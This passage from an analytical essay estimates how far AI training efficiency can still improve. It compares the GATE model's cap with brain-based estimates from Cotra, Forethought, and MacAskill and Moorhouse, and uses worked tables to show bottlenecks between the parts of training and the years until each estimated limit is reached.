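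6 × 40,000 × (1,000 × 400) ≈ 10¹¹ FLOP

The theorem concerns the number of examples, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. That gives a minimum of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 25,000x less than the 4 × 10²¹ FLOP a leading image classifier took. The estimate that about 10 orders of magnitude remain mistakenly uses 1,000, the number of categories in ImageNet. The corrected minimum isn't a proved limit either, because the factor of 6 describes today's way of training.

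Another argument compares the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain might use while growing up with Davidson's estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP for training AI that can do all cognitive tasks, which is 12 orders of magnitude more. The last argument extends the trend. Efficiency has improved by about 4 orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another 4 are more likely than not.

The cap is 100,000x in the text but 10,000x in the parameter table. Both figures are far below what the first two arguments suggest and close to what the third suggests. The cap amounts to a guess that the next ten years or so will resemble the last ten. Users of the model can set it anywhere from 50x to 100 million x.

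### The brain as a yardstick

The 10²⁴ figure comes from Cotra's Bio Anchors report. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP as a person grows up. The conversion from brain cells to arithmetic is very uncertain, and Epoch AI allows for an error of 100x in either direction in a related brain-based figure.

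Forethought compares this figure with the training compute of a hypothetical GPT-6. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and another increase of that size would put GPT-6 at about 10²⁹ FLOP. If that model were as capable as a person, it would have needed 100,000 times as much compute as a person to learn. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that language models learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans". Their figure comes from the same projection rather than a measurement, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

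The real gap may be smaller. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest training runs have grown 5x a year since then, they now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 times the human figure. Today's models also outperform people at many tasks and fail at others, so no single ratio describes the difference well.

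The comparison leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain, while a developer starts training from random parameters. Counting evolution would make the human total far larger, and people might then be the less efficient learners.

But evolution resembles research more than training. It produced a way of learning, and forecasters don't count researchers' failed experiments as training compute. Evolution also passes on little information, since the human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. That is far too little to set the strengths of some 100 trillion connections in the brain, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

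This reply seems right about the ceiling. If the brain estimate is sound, some learning method compact enough to fit in a genome can reach human ability with about 10²⁴ FLOP. But that is no reason to expect researchers to find the method soon, since evolution needed an immense search to find it.

### Beyond the brain

Forethought thinks the limit is well beyond the brain, because evolution searches blindly and has to work with living cells. Brains can't reuse one set of connection strengths in many places, the way artificial networks do. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and they can share what they learn only through language. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that, at the ratio of data to size that suits language models, a network as large as the brain should learn from about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. Forethought estimates that these factors add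 another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to the 5 from the brain comparison, which makes 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12.

A gain of 12 orders of magnitude would cut the 10²⁹ FLOP for the hypothetical GPT-6 to 10¹⁷, which one Nvidia H100 could perform in a minute or two. With the standard formula and 20 tokens per parameter, that would train a model with 29 million parameters on 580 million tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, all its knowledge and skill would have to fit into 58 megabytes. A gain of 9 orders of magnitude would allow about 900 million parameters, which is easier to believe. Reaching the midpoint would probably take a method that breaks the usual relationship between parameters, data and compute, or a model that looks up most facts instead of learning them.

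The room left for efficiency gains also depends on the capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, from about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to 3 × 10¹⁸. A further reduction of 12 orders of magnitude would leave 3 million operations, or roughly one for each word in 30 novels, which is too few for any method to learn to write English. Simple capabilities must therefore reach their limits much earlier than difficult ones, so a single cap for all of them is at best a rough average.

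### Parts that reach their limits first

Individual sources of progress can run out long before overall efficiency stops improving. If a developer's chips run at 50% of their peak speed, better software can at most double their output. DeepSeek-V3's training ran at about 23% of peak speed, which left room for a gain of at most 4.3x. Byrnes pointed out that companies may count such gains as algorithmic progress.

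The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe end in a similar way, because training has parts that improve at different speeds. With two parts, total compute is the sum of the compute for each. If A₁ and A₂ are the inverses of those two amounts, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the first part takes 90% of the compute and becomes 10x more efficient every year, while the second takes 10% and improves only 1.5x a year.

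| Year | Compute still needed | Gain during the year | Second part's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | – | 10% |
| 1 | 15.7% | 6.4x | 43% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 2.9x | 83% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 1.7x | 97% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.5x | Over 99% |

By the third year, further gains in the first part hardly matter, even though it is still far from any limit of its own. Researchers would presumably notice this and work on the second part, or look for a design that doesn't need it. The slowdown is therefore permanent only if the second part has a real limit and no substitute.

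### How long the room would last

Dividing the logarithm of each estimate by the logarithm of the annual rate gives the number of years until efficiency reaches the limit.

| Estimate | Room for improvement | Years at 3x a year | Years at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, parameter table | 10,000x | 8.4 | 4 |
| *GATE*, text | 100,000x | 10.5 | 5 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, to match human learning | 100,000x | 10.5 | 5 |
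| Forethought, low end | 10⁹x | 18.9 | 9 |
| Forethought, midpoint | 10¹²x | 25.2 | 12 |
| Forethought, high end | 10¹⁵x | 31.4 | 15 |

*GATE* counts from the start of 2025, so almost two of its years have already passed. The other estimates count from the hypothetical GPT-6.

Progress would probably slow before these dates. In *GATE*, growth falls steadily as efficiency approaches the cap. With a cap of 100,000x and a starting rate of 3x a year, a 316x gain, which is halfway to the cap on a logarithmic scale, takes 7.3 years instead of the 5.2 it would take at a constant rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that an AI-driven acceleration could fade before it reaches the absolute limit. If it were equally likely to fade at any doubling, it would on average get halfway to the limit on the same scale.

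In their scenario without such an acceleration, efficiency rises only 1,000x in a decade, because of a shortage of compute rather than a limit on algorithms. They expect training runs to grow another 10,000x before running into power and other constraints, and assume that algorithms will keep improving in the same proportion to compute.

For forecasts up to 2030, the choice of cap matters if progress is 10x a year, but not if it is 3x. From the start of 2025 to the end of 2030, 3x a year compounds to 729x, which is below both of *GATE*'s caps, while 10x a year compounds to a million, which is above both. The caps largely extend a past trend of about 2.5x a year, so a forecaster who believes the true rate is 10x should also expect a higher cap than *GATE*'s, rather than a halt around 2029.
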